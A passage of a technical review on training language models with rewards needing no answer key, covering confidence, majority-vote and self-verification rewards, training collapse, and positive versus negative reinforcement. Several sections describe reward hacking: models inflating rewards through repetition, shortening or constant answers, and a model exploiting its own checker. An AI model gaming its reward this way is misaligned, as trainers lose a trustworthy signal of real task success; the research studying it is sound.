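|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.0 | 56.0 | 53.0 | 94% |
| Self-certainty | Qwen2.5-3B | 54.4 | 63.6 | 61.2 | 74% |
| Self-certainty | Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 100% |
| Self-certainty | Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.6 | 49.4 | 47.6 | 69% |
| Self-certainty | OLMo2-7B-SFT | 30.2 | 37.4 | 37.2 | 97% |
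| Negative entropy | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43.8 | 73.0 | 70.8 | 92% |
| Negative entropy | Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 40.6 | 52.0 | 41.0 | 4% |

Qwen2.5-1.5B started at 9.0% because it mostly answered the chat-style prompt with repetitive nonsense. Its 94% is therefore mainly evidence that confidence training can teach a model to give readable answers.

The OLMo result is more surprising because only the correctness reward clearly helped this model in Shao and colleagues' experiments. But the correctness gain is only 7.2 points, so a 2-point error in one score would change the share by about 28 percentage points. The two teams also measured different starting scores, 30.2% and 21.4%, which suggests that the prompt affects this model a lot. The Llama results also conflict, but the two runs used different models, training problems and confidence measures, so it's unclear which of these explains the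 conflict.

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with negative entropy as the reward raised its average over five mathematics benchmarks from 24.9% to 42.9%. Correctness rewards reached 42.1% with GRPO and 43.9% with RLOO, so the algorithm mattered about as much as the choice between confidence and correctness. Minimizing entropy directly as a loss reached 40.2% with only one response per prompt. Agarwal and colleagues didn't test a format reward, which is a serious gap for this model. When Shao and colleagues trained with a format reward, the model reached 71.4% on MATH-500 after 150 steps, slightly above the 70.8% that Agarwal and colleagues report.

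The gains from confidence training also seem to come early. Intuitor had raised Qwen2.5-3B's MATH-500 score to 61.8% after 10 of its 58 steps, and it finished at 61.2%. The correctness run had reached 59.6% by step 10 and finished at 63.6%. Intuitor therefore recovered 142% of the correctness run's gain at step 10 and 74% at the end.

### Transfer from mathematics to code

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics and tested it on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Training with self-certainty as the reward raised the model's score from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training with the correctness reward lowered it to 8.5%. They suggest that self-certainty generalizes better because it rewards the whole response, not just the final answer.

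Judging from their sample outputs, some of Intuitor's advantage may simply come from the model attempting more problems. On one problem, the untrained model returned only the template's placeholder, "# YOUR CODE HERE", and still did so after 20 steps of Intuitor. It was attempting a solution by step 30 and had a correct one by step 40. The correctness-trained model returned the same placeholder on another problem and refused to answer a third.

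The advantage over correctness training did not appear on larger models. On LiveCodeBench, Intuitor scored 19.0% with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 20.0% for correctness training, and 30.0% with Qwen2.5-14B, compared with 29.6%. Even on the 3B model, the advantage depended on the penalty for drifting from the original model. Intuitor scored 8.1% with no penalty and 9.0% with a very small one, so the whole gain disappeared.

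Agarwal and colleagues trained a separate model on programming prompts. With negative entropy as the reward, its average score on two coding tests rose from 22.3% to 27.0%, close to the 27.5% from RLOO with a correctness reward. Training with the direct loss raised the score to only 22.8%.

### Confidence against format, random and majority-vote rewards

Prabhudesai and colleagues compared RENT with several other rewards that need no answer key. They trained on the benchmark questions themselves, without the answers, except for GSM8K, where they used its separate training problems. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

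| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 90.6 | 76.2 | 42.3 | 11.0 | 31.1 |
| Random | 91.0 | 77.4 | 45.9 | 15.6 | 34.2 |
| Format | 91.3 | 77.4 | 45.8 | 15.6 | 33.8 |
| Majority vote | 93.3 | 82.2 | 52.1 | 17.2 | 34.6 |
| Self-certainty | 92.9 | 78.3 | 52.5 | 20.0 | 33.7 |
| Negative entropy | 91.1 | 82.3 | 51.8 | 27.0 | 36.5 |

The negative entropy reward beat the format reward by 4.9 points on MATH-500 and 6.0 on AMC, so better formatting can't explain all of its gain. The random and format rewards gave almost identical scores, both averaging 2.6 points above the untrained model. A random reward can't teach formatting directly, so this small rise may come from something common to all the runs.

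RENT has the best average in the table, but its lead over majority vote comes entirely from AIME, where it is ahead by 9.8 points, or about three problems. On the other four benchmarks, majority vote averages 0.1 points more. There is also no run trained with a correctness reward, so we can't use these results to calculate how much of the gain from correctness RENT recovers.

Across all six of Prabhudesai and colleagues' models, negative entropy beat the format reward in 25 of 30 comparisons. Three of the five exceptions were on GSM8K, the only benchmark where the models weren't trained on the test questions. Most of the models already scored above 85% there, which left little room to improve. But Mistral-7B-Instruct started at 38.1% and reached 49.2% with negative entropy, compared with only 39.3% with the format reward.

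### Ten steps on one prompt

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, used the direct loss to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B for just 10 steps on responses to a single prompt, the sail problem that Wang and colleagues had used for one-example RL. The MATH-500 score rose from 53.0% to 78.8%. A published model trained on one example with a correctness reward scored 78.6%. The average over six tests of mathematics, logic and code rose from 29.2% to 51.1%, a gain of 21.9 points, although the paper's table gives the gain as 24.9 and its text as 24.7.

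Computing the loss doesn't require correct answers, but choosing the prompt does, because Gao and colleagues looked for a problem on which the model's solutions varied most between right and wrong. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, this variance is $p(1-p)$, which is highest at 50%.

The 78.8% headline score is also probably far above that of a typical run. Gao and colleagues trained 13,440 models and found that changing only the random seed could change average scores by up to a factor of two. For their final results, they preferred a sampling temperature that made scores more variable because the best scores were higher. Comparing 78.8% with one published correctness-trained model therefore doesn't fairly measure how much of the gain from correctness rewards a confidence reward recovers.

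On other models, the method's peak gains were smaller. The average over four mathematics benchmarks rose from 29.6% to 37.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 23.6% to 24.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. To address contamination, the later conference version, *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* (2026), adds a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained from scratch on data without benchmark problems. It reports substantial gains for that model too. If these hold up, memorized test problems can't fully explain the method's gains.

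### Are confident answers more often right?

Zhao and colleagues found that correct responses to MATH-500 problems had higher self-certainty than wrong ones, and that Intuitor training made this difference clearer. Prabhudesai and colleagues measured how well confidence in different parts of a response predicted accuracy. The link was strongest near the end of the response, but weak at the beginning and for the tokens of the final answer. A plausible reason for the weak link at the final answer is that the model has already worked the answer out and only needs to copy it, which it can do confidently whether the answer is right or wrong.

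GRPO needs a stricter version of this premise, in which the model is more confident in right answers than in wrong answers to the same problem, because GRPO only compares answers to the same problem. Suppose a model solves 90% of easy problems and 10% of hard ones, and is more confident on the easy ones. Its confident answers will be right more often across the whole test, even if it is equally confident in right and wrong answers to each problem. In that case, the reward can't help GRPO tell right answers from wrong ones. Both measurements appear to combine responses to different problems, so they don't show whether the stricter premise holds. RENT's lead over the random reward is better evidence, though only indirect.

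Confidence and correctness differ most clearly when a model repeats itself. Once a response starts to loop, each next token is easy to predict, so entropy is low even though the response never reaches an answer. Zhao and colleagues used negative entropy as the reward to train Qwen2.5-1.5B, which often looped, and the model ended up writing the same character for every prompt. On Qwen2.5-3B, negative entropy and self-certainty reached similar peaks, but only the negative-entropy run then declined. Negative entropy worked better for Prabhudesai and colleagues, perhaps because they used instruction-tuned models, which probably loop less.

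A model can also be confident for reasons unrelated to the task. Agarwal and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to predict a person's views from statements about that person's values. Entropy minimization barely raised its accuracy, from 65.9% to 66.0–66.3%. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the model's confidence reflected general values from pretraining rather than that person's views.

### Does more confidence bring more accuracy?

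Training reliably raises confidence but doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. In Gao and colleagues' runs, accuracy peaked at about step 10 and then fell while the entropy loss kept dropping. As with repeated voting, training can concentrate the model on the answers it already prefers, whether or not they are correct.

More confidence isn't necessary for a gain either. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to produce more varied output, the opposite of entropy minimization, and it also improved. Tianle Wang set out to explain this result in *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance*. If lowering confidence can also produce a large gain, much of the gain from entropy minimization on Qwen2.5-Math may come from an effect both methods share, such as getting the model to finish its answers.

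Chen et al. similarly conclude from experiments with random rewards that lower entropy helps when a model already favors right solutions, but can strengthen its mistakes when it doesn't. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DeepScaleR with and without GRPO's clipping rule. With clipping, entropy fell steadily, but accuracy sometimes fell too. Without it, entropy rose and accuracy often improved, which conflicts with Shao et al.'s finding that random rewards don't work reliably without clipping. When Chen et al. switched to harder problems from past AIME contests, the model's accuracy on them fluctuated without clearly improving, while two stronger models did improve.

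This is good evidence that entropy minimization alone is not enough, but Chen et al. did not test a confidence reward. In their runs, entropy fell as a side effect of clipping, and the random reward was equally likely to go to confident and unconfident responses. RENT and Intuitor reward the more confident responses, so they can still help if those responses are more often right. In Zhao and colleagues' set-up, a random reward badly damaged Qwen2.5-3B while self-certainty improved it. The one-prompt loss is closer to Chen et al.'s experiment because it doesn't compare responses either, but training lasts only 10 steps and Gao and colleagues report the peak result.

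The order of training also matters. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with self-certainty as the reward for one pass through the data, then with correctness for a second. The model scored 67.2% on MATH-500, compared with 64.4% after two passes with correctness, though the difference is not much larger than the sampling error. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with a correctness reward still helped after entropy minimization. But when a model had already been trained by reinforcement learning, entropy minimization lowered its average score from 44.1% to 39.1%.

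## How long do self-generated rewards keep working?

In most training runs with a self-generated reward, accuracy rises early, often as fast as with a correctness reward, and then falls while the self-generated reward keeps rising. Researchers call this last stage *collapse*. The share of the gain from a correctness reward that a majority-vote or confidence reward recovers therefore depends on when the experimenter stops training.

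### The first warnings

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a majority-vote reward, taking a new vote among 32 rollouts each time a problem came up. When the training problems came from MATH or past AIME contests, the model's peak score on other contests matched that of correctness training. With the 17,398 competition problems released with DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while the correctness run kept improving. At 16 problems per step, the peak came about halfway through the first pass, so repeated problems do not explain why accuracy started to fall.

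The peak score in the DAPO run was 75% of the correctness run's final score and about twice the starting score. If the starting score is 1, the peak is 2 and the correctness run's final score is about 2.67, so the gain at the peak was only about 60% of the gain from correctness rewards.

The reward jumped just as accuracy fell. By then the model was writing an almost random string of tokens, followed by the same final answer for every problem.

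Confidence rewards can fail much sooner. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained three general-purpose Qwen base models on 7,500 MATH problems with self-certainty, negative entropy or average log-probability as the reward. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps, a third of a pass through the data, and then declined, sometimes to below its starting level. Most of the early gain came from following the format instructions. After step 20, reasoning got worse even when the researchers ignored format errors.

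Zhang and colleagues suggest that these rewards discourage words such as "but", "wait" and "because", which tend to appear where the model's next-token entropy is high. These words did become rarer during training. But this can't be the whole explanation, because He and colleagues found that base models start with higher entropy than their fine-tuned versions and still collapse sooner.

Unlike the other models in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a Qwen2.5-Math model kept improving throughout. It might still have declined with longer training, since Shafayat and colleagues saw a model from the same family collapse, though with a different reward.

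### Tuning delays the collapse

He et al. tested whether better settings could prevent collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO problems with five self-generated rewards, tuning the settings separately for each. A standard run used 64 problems per step and 8 rollouts per problem, so one pass through the problems took about 270 steps. They measured accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, averaging 32 samples per problem.

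The timing of collapse depended heavily on the training settings. With majority vote, splitting each batch into updates on one problem at a time caused collapse within 20 steps, because most updates then used rollouts from an outdated version of the model. A penalty for drifting from the original model delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. Runs with 32 rollouts per problem collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with 8 or fewer lasted the whole pass. This is surprising, since more rollouts make the vote more reliable. He and colleagues think more rollouts also strengthen the push towards the majority answer.

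Even with the most stable settings combined, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the training data. The researchers conclude that collapse is a fundamental limit of these rewards. I think there is good evidence that tuning delays collapse, but one long run on a small model can't show that collapse is inevitable. Self-certainty is a partial exception, since it stayed stable at every number of rollouts tested, though it produced little gain.

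### Short answers, repetition and slow decline

The five rewards failed in three different ways, and the formulas explain much of the difference.

One reward was the probability of the whole response, $\prod_t p(y_t)$, which favors short responses just as summed log-probability does. If one response in a group of 8 is much shorter than the rest, it gets nearly all the reward. GRPO then gives it an advantage of about +2.65 and the others about −0.38, whether or not the short one is correct, so the model learned to write shorter and shorter answers.

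Negative entropy and log-probability, both averaged over the tokens, produced the opposite failure. Suppose a 200-token solution has an average entropy of 0.40 nats, and the model then repeats itself for another 200 tokens at 0.02 nats. The average entropy falls to

$$\frac{200 \times 0.40 + 200 \times 0.02}{400} = 0.21$$

The reward therefore rises from −0.40 to −0.21 although the solution hasn't changed, and more repetition raises it further. Repetition also raises average log-probability, because the model gives repeated tokens a high probability. Under both rewards, responses filled up with repetition.

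Majority vote and self-certainty declined slowly and did not collapse within one pass. The majority-vote reward depends only on the final answer, so a model can't raise it by writing less or repeating itself. But a model that answers 7 to every problem earns the same full reward as one that solves them all. The reward also doesn't require readable reasoning, which is consistent with the random tokens in Shafayat and colleagues' collapsed model.

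Self-certainty's slow decline is harder to explain, because self-certainty is also an average over tokens, so repetition should be able to raise it. He and colleagues attribute the slow decline to the comparison with a uniform distribution, which they consider gentler than maximizing probability directly.

### What training does to a single problem

He et al. trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, using average log-probability as the reward. Each run lasted 100 rounds of 8 rollouts. The model's greedy answer, produced by always picking the most likely token, changed from right to wrong or wrong to right on only three problems. On the other 22, the model became more confident in an answer that was already right or already wrong.

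The outcome depended mostly on whether the rollout with the highest reward was right. On the two problems where the model's top answer went from wrong to right, its most confident rollout was usually right. On the one problem where the top answer went from right to wrong, the most confident rollout kept switching between right and wrong answers. A confidence reward can therefore correct a mistake if the model is already more confident in its better solutions.

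Training on wrong answers can also help with other problems. He et al. picked six problems on which the most confident rollout was usually wrong and trained on each one separately. The model became more confident in its mistakes on them, but its top answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right.

Those two test problems were the two that training had corrected in the 25-problem study, so He and colleagues already knew that confidence favoured the right answer on them. The experiment shows that training on one problem can sharpen the model's answers to another, but not how often this helps. A random set of test problems would probably have included some that got worse.

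### Why small training sets avoid collapse

The number of training problems affects whether training collapses. He and colleagues used the majority-vote reward on random subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems, training for 600 steps with 32 problems per step in every run. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. In three repetitions with different random seeds, all of the 512-problem runs collapsed and none of the 32-problem runs did.

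The model repeated the small sets far more, practicing each problem 600 times in the 32-problem set but seeing most problems only once in the 16,384-problem set. He et al. suggest that a small set leads the model to memorize a few answers without changing its general behavior. After 600 steps, the 32-problem model had a KL divergence of only 0.057 from the original, and the 512-problem model about twice that. The smaller set did change the model less, which fits their explanation, but a factor of two seems small for such different outcomes.

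GRPO itself may be part of the answer. With 32 problems, the vote soon becomes nearly unanimous, so most groups give no learning signal and training mostly stops before it can do much damage. With thousands of problems, there are always more groups with differing answers, so training continues.

This helps explain why TTRL worked well on small benchmarks. He and colleagues trained the same model on the 40 AMC 2023 problems without their answers, and accuracy on both AMC and AIME 2024 rose and then levelled off. With the full DAPO set and the same batch size, accuracy rose and then fell. Training on their 32 problems with wrong majority answers did not cause collapse either, so correct labels do not explain why training on small sets was stable.

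### Collapse as a problem of shared parameters

The theorem about repeated voting can't explain this dependence on size, because it treats each problem separately. If the theorem described everything that happened, the number of other problems in the set would not matter, and there would be no reason for all of them to end up with the same answer.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) proposes that collapse happens because all the problems share the model's parameters. Learning to give a particular answer to one problem can make the model slightly more likely to give it to every other problem. Each problem gets only a small part of the training, but a change that affects all of them accumulates with every update.

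In Ding's simplified model, every problem has the same two possible answers, + and −. The model answers + to problem $i$ with probability $p_i$, and $z_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$. With three rollouts per vote, the average push on $z_i$ from its own vote is

$$F(z_i) = p_i(1-p_i)(2p_i-1)$$

This is positive when the model prefers + and negative when it prefers −. With $N$ problems, learning rate $\eta$ and a shared parameter of strength $\lambda$, the average change is

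$$\dot{z}_i = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle$$

where $\langle F\rangle$ is the average push over all problems. The first term sharpens each problem separately and gets weaker as $N$ grows. The second moves all the problems together, and its strength doesn't depend on $N$.

Suppose the model answers + 60% of the time on half the problems and 40% on the other half. The pushes are +0.048 and −0.048, so they cancel. If a chance fluctuation then raises every $z_i$ by 0.25, the pushes become +0.071 and −0.019, and their average moves all the problems further towards +. If the model had started at 90% and 10%, the same fluctuation would give pushes of +0.062 and −0.082, which would move the problems back. The switch from amplifying the fluctuation to reversing it happens at 79% confidence.

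Training is therefore a race. If the model becomes sure of its separate answers quickly enough, fluctuations die out, but with more problems this takes longer and a shared bias has more time to grow. Ding derives a critical number of problems,

$$N_c \simeq \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln\left[F^\star/F(a)\right]}$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the initial fluctuation, $a$ is the starting confidence on the $z$ scale, and $F^\star \approx 0.096$ is the largest possible push. Above $N_c$, all the problems should end up with the same answer.

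### Testing the coupling account

The formula predicts that the threshold is sharp, that it falls as $1/\lambda^2$ with stronger coupling, that batch size hardly affects it, and that a model that starts out confident enough never collapses. Ding's simulations agreed with all four predictions. Increasing $\lambda$ from 0.035 to 0.28 lowered the threshold from 5,750 problems to 60, while a 16-fold increase in batch size raised it only from 355 to 765.

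With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a starting confidence of 62%, the threshold was 536 problems. This is close to the range of 128 to 512 where He and colleagues saw collapse begin, but it doesn't confirm the theory, because Ding chose $\lambda$ freely. The simulations also share most of the theory's assumptions, so they mainly check the mathematics.

A better test used small Transformer networks that learned to judge whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. After some training with correct labels, they continued with only the majority-vote reward. Ding built one version in which no parameter could push every problem towards the same answer. It collapsed in none of 168 runs. With a strong shared parameter added back, it collapsed in 335 of 336. This is good evidence that the coupling causes this form of collapse in these networks.

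The theory was much worse at forecasting individual cases. Predictions based on measurements of the untrained networks matched the usual outcome in 71% of cases, while always predicting collapse would have matched it in 73%. In one set of runs, the theory predicted almost no growth of a shared bias, yet 17 of 42 collapsed. Ding also tried a bonus for keeping the two answers balanced, which stopped the network from giving one answer to everything. Accuracy still fell to chance, because the network settled on a different rule unrelated to the task.

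Ding did not test any pretrained language model, and one of He and colleagues' results fits the theory poorly. Under the theory, larger groups should raise the critical number of problems and so make collapse less likely, but their language-model runs collapsed earlier with groups of 16 or 32 rollouts than with groups of 8. The two experiments are not quite comparable, because Ding adjusted the learning rate for group size.

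The single-problem theory, in which training sharpens the model's answers to each problem, explains why self-generated rewards can produce early gains and why they seldom correct a confident mistake. The coupling theory gives a reason why training-set size matters and why a model can end up giving the same answer to every problem. It doesn't explain why responses become shorter or repetitive, which follows more directly from the formulas for the confidence rewards.

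### Using collapse to choose a model

He et al. measure the time to collapse with the *Model Collapse Step*, the step at which fewer than 1% of the majority-vote rewards agree with the rewards a true answer key would give. Agreement can fall this low because a collapsed model gives the same wrong answer in nearly every rollout, so the majority vote rewards nearly every rollout while the answer key would reward almost none.

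Across seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, those that collapsed later also gained more on AIME 2024 from ordinary correctness training. The Model Collapse Step predicted this gain better than the difference between the untrained model's pass@256 and pass@1. Measuring it also took 5.6 times fewer tokens than running the correctness training on all seven models.

In the fast version of the test, three models collapsed after 14 to 22 steps and four after 112 to 195. The correlation may mostly reflect the difference between these two groups. In separate tests, smaller models outlasted larger ones, with Qwen3-1.7B staying stable longer than Qwen3-4B. It would be odd if the smaller model also had more to gain from correctness training, so the measure may be less useful for comparing models of different sizes.

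The test, as He and colleagues define it, needs correct answers because it compares each majority-vote reward with the true one, although they describe it as needing none. A laboratory without an answer key would have to detect collapse in another way, perhaps from a sudden jump in the reward.

### When should a comparison stop?

Stopping early makes a self-generated reward look better than it would in a longer run. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, confidence rewards matched or beat correctness training at first, so the share of the correctness-training gain they recovered could be 100% or more near step 20. That share became negative once accuracy fell below the starting score.

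Shafayat and colleagues recommend using a small validation set with known answers to stop training when accuracy peaks. This is sensible in practice, but as with the format and phrase rewards, the result then depends partly on those answers. To isolate the reward's effect, the experimenter should fix the number of steps in advance or use a stopping rule that needs no correct answers, and report the whole accuracy curve for both rewards.

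Fixed labels may also delay collapse, because a model that answered 7 to everything would earn a reward only on the few problems labelled 7. Shao and colleagues used fixed labels in their majority-vote run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the gain hardly changed between steps 150 and 300. By the end, their model had been trained on two to three times as many problems, counting repeats, as Shafayat and colleagues' model had at its peak. The training data and settings also differed, so this comparison is only suggestive. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) tries to prolong the gains from self-certainty by using it to compare responses and applying the feedback selectively.

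### Checking an answer instead of trusting it

Some problems are much easier to check than to solve. In Countdown, for example, the player must combine a few given numbers to reach a target. Finding a correct expression can take many attempts, but checking one requires only simple arithmetic.

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 Countdown problems. After the model wrote an expression, it received a second prompt to check that the expression used each number once and reached the target. The model's verdict was the reward. Both models reached much higher accuracy with this *self-verification* reward than with average log-probability as the reward.

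Around step 200, the model began to exploit its own checker, and its verdicts became less accurate. They then recovered, and true accuracy kept rising throughout. An instruction-tuned version of the smaller model started above 60% and passed 80%. It worked with both checking prompts that He and colleagues tried, while the base version worked with only one.

The result is promising but narrow. Average log-probability is a weak baseline because it was one of the rewards that led to repetition, and He and colleagues did not compare self-verification with majority vote on this task. They also report only that the share of correct verdicts settled above 50%, so nearly half could still have been wrong.

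Self-verification still relies on the model's judgment, but the model is checking arithmetic, which has a definite answer, whereas a confidence reward measures how sure the model was while writing. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn more generally that rewards become easier to exploit as they depend less on independent evidence. A calculator would be a safer checker for Countdown because training the model can't change the calculator's results. But that would make the reward a correctness reward, even without an answer key.

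## Does the gain come from rewarding right answers or from penalizing wrong ones?

A correctness reward makes right rollouts more likely and wrong ones less likely, and researchers can train a model on either kind of update alone. *Positive-only reinforcement* uses only the right rollouts, and *negative-only reinforcement* uses only the wrong ones. Both need the answer key, so unlike a format reward, neither can show that the gain didn't require the key. Comparing them can help show which kind of update produces the gain and how each affects the variety of the model's answers.

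Like the full correctness reward, each half also teaches the model to give readable answers.

### One update on three tokens

Suppose a model chooses among three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If it picks token $y$, the derivative of that token's log-probability with respect to the logit $z_v$ of any token $v$ is

$$\frac{\partial \log p(y)}{\partial z_v} = \mathbb{1}[v=y] - p(v)$$

where $\mathbb{1}[v=y]$ is 1 for the chosen token and 0 for the others. For the first token, the derivatives are +0.5, −0.3 and −0.2. Reinforcing it with a step of size 1 adds these numbers to the logits, which multiplies the probabilities by $e^{0.5}$, $e^{-0.3}$ and $e^{-0.2}$. The products are 0.824, 0.222 and 0.164, and dividing by their sum gives the new probabilities. Penalizing the token subtracts the same numbers from the logits.

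| Update | First token | Second token | Third token | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.03 |
| Reinforce the first | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Penalize the first | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 1.08 |
| Reinforce the third | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 1.06 |
| Penalize the third | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.84 |

Reinforcing the most likely token concentrates the distribution. Penalizing it moves probability to the alternatives, and more than two thirds of that probability goes to the second most likely token, which the model already preferred to the third. Reinforcing the rarest token instead raises entropy, and penalizing it lowers entropy, so the sign of the reward doesn't determine whether the output becomes more or less varied.

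Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) use a similar calculation in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* to argue that penalties preserve what a model knows. If a wrong solution contains a token with a probability of 99%, such as an ordinary piece of grammar, the derivative for that token's logit is only 0.01, so the penalty hardly affects it. Their calculation differentiates the probability instead of its logarithm, which multiplies every derivative by $p(y)$ and makes updates on rare tokens look smaller than they are. Their training loss divides by the old probability, so the factor of $p(y)$ cancels in the first update on each batch.

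### The same update on average

Giving right answers 1 point and wrong ones 0 differs only by a constant from giving them 0 and −1. Let $s$ be the chance that a rollout is right and $g$ the gradient of its log-probability. Over all the rollouts a model might write, $g$ averages to zero, because their probabilities always sum to 1. If right rollouts get a reward of $a$ and wrong ones $-b$, the expected update is therefore

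$$a\,s\,\mathbb{E}[g \mid \text{right}] - b\,(1-s)\,\mathbb{E}[g \mid \text{wrong}] = (a+b)\,s\,\mathbb{E}[g \mid \text{right}]$$

Positive-only training ($a=1$, $b=0$) and negative-only training ($a=0$, $b=1$) produce the same average change in the logits. If the first token in the example always leads to a right answer and the other two always lead to wrong ones, each method changes the three logits by +0.25, −0.15 and −0.10 on average.

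So each half contains the whole correctness signal, at least on average and for a first small step. Differences between real runs must come from what the formula leaves out, such as small samples, repeated updates on one batch, clipping, and averaging over responses of different lengths.

Feedback is probably the most important of these. When a model happens to write one of several valid solutions and training reinforces it, the model becomes more likely to write that solution again and have it reinforced again. Penalized responses become rarer, so they are penalized less often. The difference is clearest when all 8 rollouts on a problem are right. GRPO and negative-only training then make no update, but positive-only training with a fixed reward reinforces them all, and the model gradually settles on one solution by chance.

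### Penalties alone on Qwen2.5-Math

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 MATH problems, with 8 rollouts per problem. The one-sided runs used either only the right rollouts, each rewarded +1, or only the wrong ones, each rewarded −1. They then sampled 256 answers to each test problem.

| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 | AMC 2023 pass@1 | AMC 2023 pass@256 |
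|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Positive-only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Negative-only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Weighted | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

Negative-only training recovered 95% of GRPO's pass@1 gain on MATH and 96% on AMC, while positive-only training recovered 83% and 104%. Both have the same expected update, which helps explain why either one alone can produce nearly the whole gain.

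The runs differ much more at large $k$. With four samples per MATH problem, the positive-only model already scored 81.6% against the untrained model's 83.7%, and with 256 samples it was 5.7 points behind. Training had made it less likely to find a right answer in many attempts, even though it was more likely to give one on a single attempt. Zhu and colleagues say that negative-only training improves on the untrained model across the whole range of $k$, but at 256 samples it only ties on MATH and AMC and leads by two problems out of 30 on AIME.

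The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the PPO and GRPO runs included a penalty for drifting from the original model and the one-sided runs did not. No run rewarded format alone, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from finished, readable answers.

The weighted row is the variant Zhu and colleagues propose. It trains on both right and wrong answers but gives right answers a tenth of the usual weight, so the rewards are +0.1 and −1. By the formula above, its expected update has the same direction as the equal-weight update and 55% of its size. Any benefit must therefore come from the side effects of giving right answers less weight. The results don't include an equal-weight version of the same algorithm, which would have been the natural comparison.

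Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, later tested the weighted method on three models. It beat DAPO on each by 0.8 to 1.2 points, averaged over five benchmarks. When they varied the weights on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it worked best to reward successes half as strongly as they penalized failures. Doubling the weight on successes had much the same effect as halving the weight on failures, so the ratio between the weights mattered more than their absolute size.

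### How positive updates reduce variety

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence on entropy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the DAPO problems with ordinary GRPO, with GRPO using only the tokens with positive advantages, and with GRPO using only those with negative advantages. The model's average entropy on a sample of the problems was 0.37 nats before training. It ended at 0.01 in the positive-only run, 0.02 with ordinary GRPO, and 0.88 in the negative-only run. Negative-only training therefore more than doubled entropy here, whereas in Zhu and colleagues' experiment it had kept entropy close to its original level.

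Jin and colleagues explain the loss by noting that a model mostly samples tokens that are already likely, so positive updates mostly make those tokens likelier. This can't be the full explanation, because rare tokens get a larger push when they are sampled, which cancels the effect on average unless right answers favor the likely tokens. They also tested a published formula that predicts the change in entropy from the covariance between a token's log-probability and its advantage, but the measured correlation was weak, perhaps because the formula assumes a simpler optimizer than the one they used. The one-sided runs are therefore better evidence than the explanation or the formula.

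It also matters which right answers the training reinforces. Tang and colleagues multiplied the advantages of selected tokens by 5 or by 0.2. As in the three-token example, giving unlikely tokens more weight raised entropy when the tokens were in right answers and lowered it when they were in wrong ones. Gu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR*, found a similar effect across problems. They trained on both right and wrong answers but gave right answers more weight on problems that the model rarely solved. On two Qwen models, this led to higher entropy and accuracy than constant weights did. Rewarding right answers seems to reduce variety mainly when it reinforces what the model already tends to do.

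A correctness reward can work without lowering the model's entropy. Jin and colleagues added an adjustable bonus that held the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B near its starting level. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks reached 45.4%, compared with 45.0% for ordinary GRPO. This is evidence against the idea that correctness training helps this model mainly by making it more confident.

### Does a penalty only redistribute what the model knows?

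Zhu and colleagues conclude that negative-only training refines existing knowledge and doesn't introduce entirely new behavior. Their best evidence comes from Qwen3-4B, which they trained and tested with its thinking mode, in which it writes out long reasoning before answering, switched off. Negative-only training raised its MATH pass@1 to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% the untrained model scores with thinking switched on, so penalties were enough to bring out an ability the model already had. GRPO reached 93.9%, so the result doesn't distinguish penalties from the full reward. Positive-only training didn't improve the model, which suggests that it reinforced the short style the model was already using.

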